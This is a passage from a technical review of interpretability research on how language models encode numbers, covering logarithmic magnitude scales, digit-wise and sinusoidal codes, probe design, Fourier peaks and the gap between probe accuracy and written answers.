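For numbers, the fitted exponent $k$ was about 0.01 in all three models, which makes the power law almost identical to the logarithm. The fitting procedure may have stopped at a lower limit, since it gave the same tiny value each time, and the true compression could then be stronger than logarithmic. Cacioli compares 0.01 with human exponents such as 0.33 for brightness and suggests that the models compress more than any human sense does. This comparison seems unreliable, since the human figures come from people's ratings rather than from distances between states of their brains.

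The results are strong evidence against even spacing, but weaker evidence for a logarithmic scale in particular. Cacioli acknowledges that other smooth compressed scales would produce similar rank correlations. The distances between 26 widely spaced numbers also cannot rule out additional periodic codes for the digits.

### What Zhu and colleagues fitted

Zhu and colleagues fitted only $\log_2 x$, so their work does not contradict AlQuabeh and colleagues' finding of logarithmic spacing. Cacioli wrongly credits Zhu and colleagues with finding that linear targets work better, and presents his own findings as resolving the supposed contradiction.

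If models store numbers on a logarithmic scale, a linear probe for $\log_2 x$ should work. Later probes still lack a comparison with raw values, since Yuchi and colleagues also used $\log_2 x$.

He proposed to resolve this by noting that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so linear probes can succeed locally. This is true, but it could not have explained the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose numbers ranged from two to ten digits. The effect does matter for probes that predict raw values over a narrow range.

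### How a linear probe can read a compressed scale

Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state is exactly $\log_2 x$, and that a linear probe has to predict $x$ itself from this coordinate. If the numbers run from 90 to 110, the coordinate runs from 6.492 to 6.781. A straight line through the two endpoints gives

$$\hat x = 90 + 20\times\frac{\log_2 x - 6.492}{6.781-6.492} .$$

For $x=100$ this gives about 100.5, which is off by half a unit. The error is no larger elsewhere in the range. The R-squared of the best linear fit is above 0.999.

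Now let the numbers run from 1 to 1,000. The line through the endpoints is

$$\hat x = 1 + 999\times\frac{\log_2 x}{\log_2 1000} ,$$

which turns 10 into 334 and 100 into 667. A least-squares fit would distribute the errors differently but couldn't remove the curve. Even so, its R-squared would be about 0.75 if all numbers in the range were equally common, so a fairly respectable score for raw values can coexist with a purely logarithmic code.

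Years are an extreme case of a narrow range. From 1950 to 2020, the same endpoint method is off by about a third of a year in the middle of the range, far less than the other errors in such probes. An accurate linear probe for years therefore can't distinguish even spacing from logarithmic spacing.

A linear probe can succeed in a second way, which works over wide ranges as well as narrow ones. If the hidden states for 1, 10 and 100 form a triangle rather than lying on a line, one linear probe can output the evenly spaced values 0, 1 and 2, and another can output 1, 10 and 100 from the same hidden states. More generally, if the hidden states follow a curve that bends through several dimensions, linear probes can recover many functions of $x$ from them.

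Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, built a probe around this idea. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. His learns the target function $f$ together with the weights, minimising

$$\sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w\cdot h_i - b\right)^2$$

plus penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions. It also requires $f$ to have a fixed variance, since otherwise a function that is always zero would fit perfectly. After finding the most readable function, it looks for the next one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In LLaMA-2-7B, Modell applied it to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The model's hidden states approximately separated the decades along different directions. Combining the results for dates with those for places, he reports that linear probes could read some of the learned functions more precisely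 than the original values.

This may also help explain why PCA and PLS gave such different values of $\beta$ for the same models. If the cluster averages lay on one straight line, every direction that distinguished them would show the same spacing. The comparison isn't clean, because the two methods often used different layers. Still, there is probably no single correct answer to how a model spaces numbers. The logarithm seems to describe the overall distances well, while individual directions can have quite different scales.

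### Jumps at 10 and 100

A smooth curve also misses a jump where numbers gain a digit. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested six models on numbers from 4 to 20 and from 70 to 130, comparing the smooth logarithmic formula with one that adds a fixed amount whenever two numbers have different digit counts. The formula with a jump did better at every layer in the main range of every model. It improved the average rank correlation by 0.02–0.09 around 10 and by 0.16–0.48 around 100. Where the digit count doesn't change, it made little difference (at 150) or did slightly worse (at 15).

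Between 70 and 130, the logarithm alone fit poorly, with a best rank correlation of 0.14–0.44 depending on the model. This is partly because these numbers differ by less than a factor of two, which leaves little variation for a smooth scale to explain. Still, the excellent fits over 1 to 1,000 don't extend to close comparisons. The jump at 10 also appeared in Llama 3, which represents both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so extra tokens can't be the only cause.

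Numbers from 1 to 9 avoid the problem of digit count. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) measured how similar the hidden states for these numbers are in six older models, including BERT and GPT-2. In people, compression shows up as a size effect, meaning that 8 and 9 are harder to compare than 1 and 2. For numbers written as digits, a straight line relating average similarity to the smaller number of a pair had an R-squared of 0.84, which Shah and colleagues took as a strong size effect.

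Their test would show this effect even on an evenly spaced scale, because they averaged over all pairs with the same smaller number. If the smaller number is $m$, the average difference is $(10-m)/2$, which falls from 4.5 when $m=1$ to 1 when $m=8$, so similarity would rise steadily with $m$ even without compression. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, also related similarity to the smaller number, and found the effect in Qwen2.5-Math for "greater than" sentences but not for "smaller than" ones. This variation doesn't establish how compressed the scale is.

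Similarity ratings offer better evidence on numbers with equal token counts. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* reports similarity ratings from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for every pair of integers from 0 to 999. Each of these integers is a single token in those models. Logarithmic distance, combined with a measure of how many characters differ, explained 73% of the variation in ratings on average. Replacing logarithmic distance with ordinary numerical difference lowered this to 57%. The ratings are written answers rather than hidden states, but they support the same conclusion as the distances in Cacioli's first study.

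### Whether models use the scale to compare numbers

In that first study, Cacioli also asked models to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times as large. He estimated that Llama needed a difference of about 20%, which is in the human range, though the confidence interval runs from 4% to 36%. Qwen's accuracy also depended on the ratio, while Mistral's depended more on the absolute difference.

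Mistral scored 50% on a control that used ordinary digits, and the wording of the prompt is a more plausible explanation than the one Cacioli suggests. He suggests that Mistral's training never connected its number representations to its answers. This is unlikely because Mistral was nearly perfect on the digit comparisons he used for his first intervention experiment, and it scored at least 99.9% on similar questions in his follow-up.

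Llama and Mistral answered questions about durations and lengths at chance, even though the distances between their internal representations were logarithmic. The questions mixed units, so they required conversions such as days to years. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version in case the models performed at chance but did not run it, so the failure may have come from converting units and had nothing to do with magnitude.

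Cacioli then intervened on the hidden states of Llama during 200 comparisons, adding a vector along the direction of a probe for log-magnitude. At layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by 0.028 on average, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. He concludes that the early layers use magnitude for comparison and that the clearer pattern in later layers plays no part in it.

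This is suggestive, but the contrast was much smaller in Mistral, where the corresponding ratios were 2.9 and 2.3. The direction itself is also questionable. He fitted the probe to 26 average hidden states with 4,096 entries each, so it matched the labels perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have done so too. A later layer could also use magnitude in a way that pushing along one direction doesn't affect.

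### Could the frequency of numbers cause the compression?

Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. A system with limited capacity benefits from representing common numbers in finer detail. Neuroscientists have used this argument, known as efficient coding, to explain Weber's law in animals. Cacioli counted about six million mentions of integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. The frequency of a number $x$ was roughly proportional to $x^{-0.77}$, so a number ten times as large appeared about one-sixth as often.

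In the simplest version of efficient coding, equal lengths of the scale cover equal shares of the mentions. The position $s(x)$ of a number then grows in proportion to its frequency:

$$\frac{ds}{dx} \propto x^{-\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s(x) \propto \begin{cases} \ln x & \text{if } \alpha = 1,\\ x^{1-\alpha} & \text{if } 0<\alpha<1, \end{cases}$$

up to an added constant. With $\alpha=0.77$, this gives $x^{0.23}$, and each tenfold increase takes up about 1.7 times as much room as the previous one. That is far closer to a logarithmic scale, where the factor is 1, than to an evenly spaced one, where it is 10. Cacioli regards the observed frequencies as close enough to predict roughly logarithmic spacing. On this simple version, though, the models compress numbers somewhat more than frequency alone would predict.

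In one of his controls, the base version of Llama 3 8B, without instruction tuning, had at least as strong a logarithmic pattern as the tuned version, so the pattern comes from the initial training on text. In another, he chose 26 nouns with about the same probabilities as the numbers. Distances between the nouns correlated much more strongly with differences in meaning (rank correlations of 0.41–0.66) than with differences in frequency (0.04–0.17). Frequency by itself evidently does not arrange words along a line, although it could still affect the spacing of words that already have an order.

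Other features of text could also produce compression. The difference between 3 and 4 children matters more to the rest of a sentence than the difference between 5,003 and 5,004 residents usually does, so large neighbouring numbers may occur in more similar contexts. Because number size, frequency and context vary together in natural text, researchers can't separate their effects by observing finished models. They would need to train models on text with deliberately changed number frequencies, which Cacioli did not do.

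## Evidence that numbers are stored as digits and periodic waves

On any magnitude scale, 833 is close to 834 and far from 633, but models' mistakes often don't follow these distances. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. Llama 3 writes each of these totals as one token, so the errors do not come from writing the digits one at a time.

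In another test, the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differ in only one digit. If the model compared magnitudes alone, pairs that differ in the hundreds digit should be the easiest, because their numbers are at least 100 apart. Accuracy on those pairs was 92%, compared with 97% for the tens digit and 94% for the units.

### A circle for each digit

This led Levy and Geva to fit a separate probe for each digit. They placed the digits at equal angles around a circle, 36° apart, so that 9 and 0 are neighbours. The probe $P$ computes two weighted sums of the hidden state, and training brings these as close as possible to the coordinates of the correct digit $d_i$:

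$$\min_P \sum_i \left\lVert P h_i - \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d_i}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d_i}{10}\right)\right\rVert^2 .$$

The angle of the two outputs then gives the digit. The experiment used the numbers from 1 to 2,000, with 200 held out for testing, and was repeated in other bases. The table shows how often the probes got every digit of a held-out number right, averaged over all but the first few layers.

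| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 (the whole number on one circle) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the best layer, the base-10 probes reached an accuracy of 0.96 in Llama and 1.00 in Mistral. Base 2 is at a disadvantage because up to 11 digits must be correct, but the probes for bases 7 and 13 fail even though they need no more digits than base 10. The result is less surprising for Mistral, which splits numbers into single digits. In Llama 3, 237 is a single token, so the model must have learned from text which digits the number contains. Without any training on words, the Llama probes also worked to some extent on number words from "zero" to "fifty", with 68.6% accuracy at the best layer.

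The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. With 2,000 positions on one circle, the angle must be correct to within 0.09°, whereas a digit probe can be off by up to 18°. A hidden state that encodes magnitude well but only approximately would also fail this test.

Levy and Geva then intervened at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B. Reversing the hidden state along both directions of a digit's circle moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, which adds 5 and drops any carry. Flipping the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", the model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. A version of Zhu and colleagues' linear intervention, adjusted to target a specific number, succeeded less than 1% of the time.

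About half of the answers were either exact or close, for instance with the digit off by one. A random number below 1,000 would be within 100 of the target about a fifth of the time but almost never within one of it, so the 50% is much better evidence for the units digit than for the hundreds digit. The flip also required multiplying the reversed component by 19. Levy and Geva reasoned that the model might have other representations of the number that would otherwise outweigh the edited one.

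### Encoding 237 as three waves

A closely related code uses smooth waves instead of separate digits. For each period $T$, it turns a number $n$ into an angle, $360^\circ \times n/T$, ignoring complete turns, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. For 237:

| Period | Remainder | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | −0.68 | 0.73 |
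| 1,000 | 237 | 85.3° | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Decoding starts with the shortest period. Suppose that noise has changed the three angles to 245°, 145° and 75°.

1. At period 10, each unit takes up 36°, so 245° means 6.8. The last digit is 7.
2. At period 100, each unit takes up 3.6°, so 145° means 40.3. The nearest number ending in 7 is 37.
3. At period 1,000, each unit takes up 0.36°, so 75° means 208. The nearest number ending in 37 is 237.

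Every step tolerates an error of up to 18°. Identifying the number from the period-1,000 circle alone would require an error below 0.18°. Levy and Geva make a similar argument for digit codes. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 on a magnitude scale, but is too small to change any digit that the model stores separately.

Circular probes can't distinguish a digit code from periodic waves. In a digit code, the numbers from 30 to 39 all have the same tens angle, 108°. On the period-100 wave, they range from 108° to 140.4°. A probe that rotates the wave back by 16.2° puts all ten within 16.2° of 108°, so it always reads the tens digit correctly. Reversing the period-100 wave adds 50, as flipping the tens digit does. Levy and Geva's results therefore support a code that repeats in step with the decimal system, but the code could consist of separate digits, smooth waves or a mixture.

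*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a hybrid code, in which the hidden state for a number $a$ is approximately

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\mathsf T},$$

where the matrix $C$ is the same for every number and the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, this describes a helix. The waves go round and round while the first term, $a$ itself, keeps increasing, which distinguishes 137 from 237 even though they look the same to all four waves.

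A plain code for the last digit can produce the periods of 2 and 5, because any pattern that repeats every ten integers is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. These periods therefore don't necessarily mean that the model does anything special with even numbers or multiples of five.

### Reading exact numbers from embeddings

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík and colleagues looked for these waves in input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They used models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which all have a single token for each integer from 0 to 999. Each number has only one embedding, so testing a probe on held-out data means testing it on numbers that were not in its training data.

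Their sinusoidal probe first reduces the embedding $x$ to 100 values with a learned matrix $W$. It then scores every integer $n$ from 0 to 999,

$$\text{score}(n) = (W x)\cdot(V s(n)) ,$$

and picks the one with the highest score. Here $s(n)$ is a fixed list of sines and cosines evaluated at $n$, and $V$ is a second learned matrix. The probe can identify a number missing from its training data because the waves have known values there too.

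In 20-fold cross-validation, this probe was nearly perfect for most models and consistently beat linear probes for the raw value and for its logarithm, as well as a classifier that used binary digits instead of waves. In Llama 3 1B, its only errors were on 0, 4, 977 and 999. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little wave-like regularity. That model got only 0.05% of simple additions wrong, so accurate arithmetic doesn't seem to require such regular embeddings.

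A probe this flexible needs controls. Kadlčík and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random Gaussian vectors and, in a second control, shuffled the real embeddings among the numbers. Accuracy was zero with both. The second control is more informative because the shuffled vectors keep all the statistical properties of real embeddings except their relationship to the numbers.

The comparison with the linear probes is uneven because each linear probe outputs one value that has to round to the right integer, whereas the sinusoidal probe uses 100 values to choose from a list. The binary classifier has the same structure as the sinusoidal probe, so its lower accuracy is better evidence that the waves matter.

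Kadlčík and colleagues' result is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' claim that models encode numbers linearly, although Kadlčík and colleagues see a contradiction. Each of the 100 values is a linear function of the embedding, and only the last step, from waves to a number, is nonlinear. An embedding can contain many such waves and still have a direction that gives approximate size.

They also adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers in Llama 3 1B until the probe read them correctly. The model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. Four tokens are a small sample, but the improvement suggests that the model uses the pattern the probe detects.

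### Sinusoidal probes on hidden states

Input embeddings show only what a model starts with. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, probed the hidden states at every layer of six models, using numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal documents and mathematical problems. They also introduced a stricter probe, in which each feature has a single wave with its own learned frequency $f_j$, phase $\phi_j$ and amplitude $a_j$:

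$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_j a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j n)\,(w_j\cdot h) .$$

On numbers not in the training data, both sinusoidal probes identified the exact integer over 80% of the time in all but two cases, and over 90% of the time in most. They were more accurate than the linear and other earlier probes. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually worked on the others, so the format changes little as the number passes through the network.

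Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary text. This is a reason for caution about the many results from a single prompt template, including those of Zhu and colleagues.

Štefánik and colleagues also tested numbers spread over several tokens, up to 10<sup>18</sup>. Their probe used the last token of a number to recover the three digits in the token before it, with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was near zero for a token five places back.

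The researchers mixed the hidden state with a vector that the probe decoded as the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of a model's multiplication errors and up to 42% of its division errors. These are the best results after tuning the strength of the mixture for each layer, and the researchers had to supply the correct answer themselves. Still, the later layers could evidently use a number in this format.

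The case for "universal" number representations rests partly on a comparison of embeddings from eight models, which all shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. This perfect agreement is partly built in, because 63 was chosen as the largest number that produced it. Still, other tokens did not agree nearly as well.

### Why a Fourier peak doesn't guarantee a readable remainder

A Fourier transform takes the embeddings $e(n)$ in numerical order and measures how strongly they repeat at each period. For $N$ numbers, the component at period $T$ is

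$$F_{1/T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\,e^{-2\pi i n/T},$$

and its squared length is the power. A peak at period 10 seems to imply that a probe could read the last digit. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, show that it does not.

A simple case of their construction makes the reason clear. Write each number from 0 to 999 as $n = 10m + r$, where $r$ is the last digit, and let the whole embedding be the single value

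$$e(n) = r + m .$$

Across all numbers with the same last digit, $m$ averages 49.5, so their embeddings average $r + 49.5$. This average rises with the last digit and drops back every ten numbers, producing a peak at period 10 with about 100 times the power of neighbouring frequencies.

Yet the last digit is almost impossible to recover. The embedding of 237 is $7 + 23 = 30$, but 300, 291, 282, 273, 264, 255, 246, 228 and 219 have the same embedding, and all ten numbers end in different digits. Because numbers that share an embedding always have different last digits, a probe can be right about at most one number for each of the 109 possible values of $e(n)$. No probe can therefore exceed 10.9% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

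How well a linear probe can read the last digit depends on the variance between the averages of the last-digit groups compared with the variance within the groups, along the best available direction. In this example, the two variances are 8.25 and 833.25. If the embedding had a second coordinate equal to $m$, subtracting it from the first would give $r$ exactly. The last digit would then be perfectly readable, even though the power at period 10 would not change.

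Fu and colleagues also state that without any power at a period and its harmonics, no linear probe can beat chance. This is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers have embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. The two groups have the same average, so there is no power at period 2, but a cut at zero still classifies four of the six correctly. Logistic regression, the method they use, would do no better than chance here.

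Embeddings with more power at period 10 don't always let a probe read the last digit better. In one experiment, several models of around 300 million parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens, and the probes were scored from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. The probe scored 96 on odd versus even and 85 on the last digit for a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It stayed at chance for an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's.

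A simple count of how often each number appears in the training text also has the peaks, so they don't require a neural network. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, a transformer trained on the result still had the peaks, but its probes' performance fell to chance. When they instead moved real sequences of numbers into unrelated text, the score for the last digit was 28.8. Frequency alone can thus produce the peaks, but whether probes can read remainders depends on the contexts in which numbers appear.

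This undermines arguments based on matching frequencies, including part of the case for universal representations. It doesn't affect the accuracies on unseen numbers reported by Levy and Geva, Kadlčík and colleagues, and Štefánik and colleagues, which measure decoding directly. Fu and colleagues also found scores of at least 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3.

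Division by 7 is a harder test because the remainder depends on every digit, not just the last. Scores were near chance in seven of the eight models, but DeepSeek-V3 reached 84.4, so its embeddings must contain regularities beyond the last digit. In a follow-up with numbers up to 999,999, probes on seven smaller models recovered the last two digits almost perfectly from the final token but again failed on division by 7. The digit recovery is less impressive given that the final token of a six-digit number in Llama 3 already contains the last three digits.

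### String similarity and numerical distance

Numbers with most of their digits in common also have similar positions on most of the circles, so a periodic code should make them seem alike even when their values are far apart. The similarity ratings in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* fit this prediction. Marjieh and colleagues compared the ratings with two distances. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one number into the other, so it is 1 for 100 and 200. Their numerical distance is, apart from a tiny correction for zero,

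$$1 - e^{-|\ln x - \ln y|} = 1 - \frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)} ,$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two numbers.

Averaged over six models, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in ratings and edit distance alone explained 21%. Context changed these shares without reducing either to zero. They were 41% and 31% when the numbers were written as `str(...)`, which marks them as text in code, and 65% and 16% when they were written as `int(...)`, which marks them as integers.

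They also trained two linear probes on hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, one for numerical distance and one for edit distance. The first probe's output had a correlation of 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The second's had a correlation of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because numbers close in value often share digits.

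The mixture can lead to bad decisions. Marjieh and colleagues asked models to replace a compound that had a concentration of 785 parts per million, choosing between test tubes at 685 and 791. On three-digit problems like this one, Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the numerically more distant concentration 37% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time. With five digits, the rates were 47% and 0.41%.

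The three-wave code may explain this. If all three circles have a radius of 1, the squared distance between 785 and 685 is 0.38, because they differ only at period 1,000. Between 785 and 791 it is 3.76, almost all of it from the last digit. A model that judged similarity by overall distance in this code would choose the wrong tube. Nobody has shown that Llama does this, and it could be comparing digits in some other way.

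### Whether magnitude and periodic codes coexist

Waves with periods of 10 and 100 can't identify a number by themselves, because they have the same values for 237 and 937. The model also needs something to indicate approximate size. A rough magnitude code accurate to within 50 would be enough to choose the right hundred. The linear term in the helix model has this role, and combining it with the waves would explain how linear probes can be approximately right about numbers that sinusoidal probes identify exactly.

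It's harder to show that the rough part is a true magnitude direction rather than another, slower wave. A cosine falls steadily from 1 to −1 over half a period, so a linear probe that read only a wave of period 2,000 would have an R-squared of about 0.986 for the values from 0 to 999. Levy and Geva's plots suggest something like this in an early layer of Llama 3 8B, where the two main directions of variation place the three-digit numbers in order along a half-circle, with a smaller half-circle for 0 to 99 at its edge. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a wider range of numbers, over which a wave would turn back and a magnitude scale would continue. Zhu and colleagues' probes worked on numbers from two to ten digits long, which favours a separate code for size, although much of the probes' fit could come from digit count.

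If the codes coexist, logarithmic compression could apply only to the rough magnitude. Adding 1 moves a number 36° around the period-10 circle, whether it starts at 3 or at 903, so the periodic part of the code is evenly spaced.

The methods also differ in what they can detect:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for value or log-magnitude | Approximate size | Misses exact digits; can mistake digit count or a slow wave for magnitude |
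| Circular probe for each digit | The digits of a number | Can't distinguish separate digits from smooth waves |
| Linear probe for a remainder | Position within a cycle, such as the last digit | Gives no information about overall size |
| Sinusoidal probe | The exact integer, within the range it was built for | Can't show which part of the code the model uses |
| Fourier peak | Repetition at a given period | Doesn't show that any probe can read the remainder |

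Interventions give some support to the idea that models combine a rough magnitude code with a precise periodic one. Zhu and colleagues could usually make an answer larger by shifting the hidden state along a linear direction, but they couldn't set it to a chosen value. Levy and Geva's digit flips produced the exact intended number in 10–15% of cases. Both results are what we would expect from such a combination, but the two experiments used different models, layers and prompts. A cleaner test would be to edit both codes in the same hidden state so that they disagree, for example with a magnitude near 600 and waves for 237, and check whether the model outputs 637.

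## Probing for the ratio of two numbers

One way to estimate the log-ratio of two numbers is to apply a single-number probe to each and subtract the readings. Another is to read the ratio directly from a hidden state that comes after both numbers. Yuchi and colleagues tried both on questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?".

### The mixed-notation questions

They generated 1,400 pairs of numbers for each length from two to nine digits, then rewrote one number in each pair in scientific notation. In the main version of the data, the other number is an ordinary integer. In a second version, the numbers have up to four decimal digits. The seven open models they probed each have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

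The probes used hidden states from the question alone. To get a written answer, Yuchi and colleagues put one solved example before the question to show the model the format. They report that language models compare two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, so any difficulty comes from mixing notations.

### Three ways to read the comparison

The subtraction method uses a ridge probe for the log-magnitude of a single number. If $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the hidden states at the last token of each numeral, the estimated log-ratio is

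$$(w\cdot h_a + c) - (w\cdot h_b + c) = w\cdot(h_a-h_b).$$

The log-ratio probe is a ridge regression that predicts $\log_2(a/b)$ directly from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The classifier is a logistic regression that uses the same hidden state to predict only whether $a$ is larger than $b$.

The numbers 570 and 5.8 × 10² have log-magnitudes of 9.155 and 9.180, so their log-ratio is about −0.025. Mistral-7B's best magnitude probe had a median relative error of about 2.3%, which is $\log_2 1.023 \approx 0.033$ on the same scale. If the probe's estimate is too high by that amount for 570 and exact for 580, the estimates are 9.188 and 9.180, and subtracting them gives the wrong order. If the two errors were independent and normally distributed with this median size, subtraction would order the pair correctly about 64% of the time.

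Across the seven models, subtraction became less accurate once the numbers were within a factor of two. It was no better than guessing when the larger number was less than 15% bigger (a log-ratio below 0.2). This is worse than expected from the 2.3% figure, since under the same assumptions subtraction would be correct over 99% of the time at a log-ratio of 0.2. The results by ratio use the version of the data with decimals and cover all seven models, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The median error could also be low despite some very large errors. On numbers of two to nine digits, an R-squared of 0.998 is compatible with a root-mean-square error of 0.34, ten times the median.

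The log-ratio probe ordered pairs more accurately than subtraction at every ratio and in every model. The classifier performed about as well as the log-ratio probe in three models and much better in the other four.

### Probe accuracy and written answers

The table shows the percentage of 1,600 held-out questions that each method got right. The last two columns come from the fine-tuning experiments described below.

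| Model | Written answer, one example | Classifier probe | Written answer, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
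| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

The probes beat the written answers by 39 points on average, but the comparison favours the probes, which learned from 8,000 labelled questions while each model had one example. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 8,000 questions reduced the average gap to about five points, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then did better than its probe had.

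Some of the lowest scores on written answers also have little to do with numerical ability. Llama-2 always chose the position that held the correct answer in the solved example, and Mistral tended to do the same. All the models improved when given up to five examples, though the small ones still guessed when the log-ratio was below 0.1. GPT-4.1, a larger model whose hidden states are not public, scored 94.2% with one example.

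Research on counting suggests that the gap may also arise because a model can hold a number in a form that its output layer doesn't pick up. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), linear probes recovered counts with an R-squared of 0.997. Applying the model's output layer to hidden states from the same position gave the right count at most 23.4% of the time, and the probes' directions were no better aligned with the output layer than random directions were. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that probes on the middle and later layers read the count more precisely when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Yuchi and colleagues did not test whether the same mismatch between hidden states and output layer occurs with comparisons.

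The probes' scores are also easier to reach than they look. Both numbers in a pair have the same length, so the exponent makes no difference to which is larger. To compare 5.7 × 10² with 580, it is enough to compare 5.7 with 5.8. If leading digits are evenly distributed, a method that compared only the first digit of each number and guessed on ties would score

$$\tfrac{8}{9} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac19 \approx 94.4\% .$$

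Comparing only the first two digits would give over 99%, which is higher than any of the probes' scores (93.5% to 98.9%). The scores are therefore weak evidence that the hidden state represents how large the two numbers are, rather than how their leading digits compare.

### Adding the probe's loss to fine-tuning

Yuchi and colleagues then attached the classifier to a layer 90% of the way through the network and trained the model and the probe together. The total loss was

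$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{LM}} + 0.02\,\mathcal L_{\text{cls}} ,$$

where the first term is the usual loss on the written answer and the second is the classifier's loss. This raised average accuracy by 3.2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes it as the improvement over the base models, which was about 37 points.

Nearly half of the average gain comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which improved by 11 points. The other six models improved by an average of 1.9 points. Llama-2 got two more questions right. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 96.4% to 95.8%, a difference of only ten questions that could easily be chance.

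Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge of numbers causes better answers. The experiment is a weak test of this, because the classifier's labels are the answers to the questions. The extra loss may help only because it trains the earlier layers more directly on the task. If better knowledge of magnitudes were responsible, adding the loss of the regression probes should have helped too, but it didn't. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that regression on this data was already too accurate to improve, which is possible. A useful control would be an extra loss on an unrelated property of the same questions.

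They also found that models with better probe scores in the first three layers tended to give better written answers. That correlation is based on seven models, at least one of which was copying a position.

### Scientific papers and changes of notation

The magnitude probe was much less accurate on real text. Yuchi and colleagues extracted 5,000 numerals from scientific papers and used 4,000 for training. Mistral-7B's median error on held-out numerals was 19.06%, or about 0.25 in log base 2, with an R-squared of 0.51. With errors that large, subtracting the probe's estimates would order 570 and 580 correctly about 52% of the time. Yuchi and colleagues did not test pairs of numbers from papers, so the results for the log-ratio probe and the classifier apply only to the synthetic questions.

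They suggest that numbers in papers have many roles, which the model may represent along different directions. Mistral's hidden states have 4,096 entries, more than the number of training examples, so a probe trained on more data might also do better. They say the 2.3% error on the synthetic questions was possible only because the probes overfitted to a very specific prompt format.

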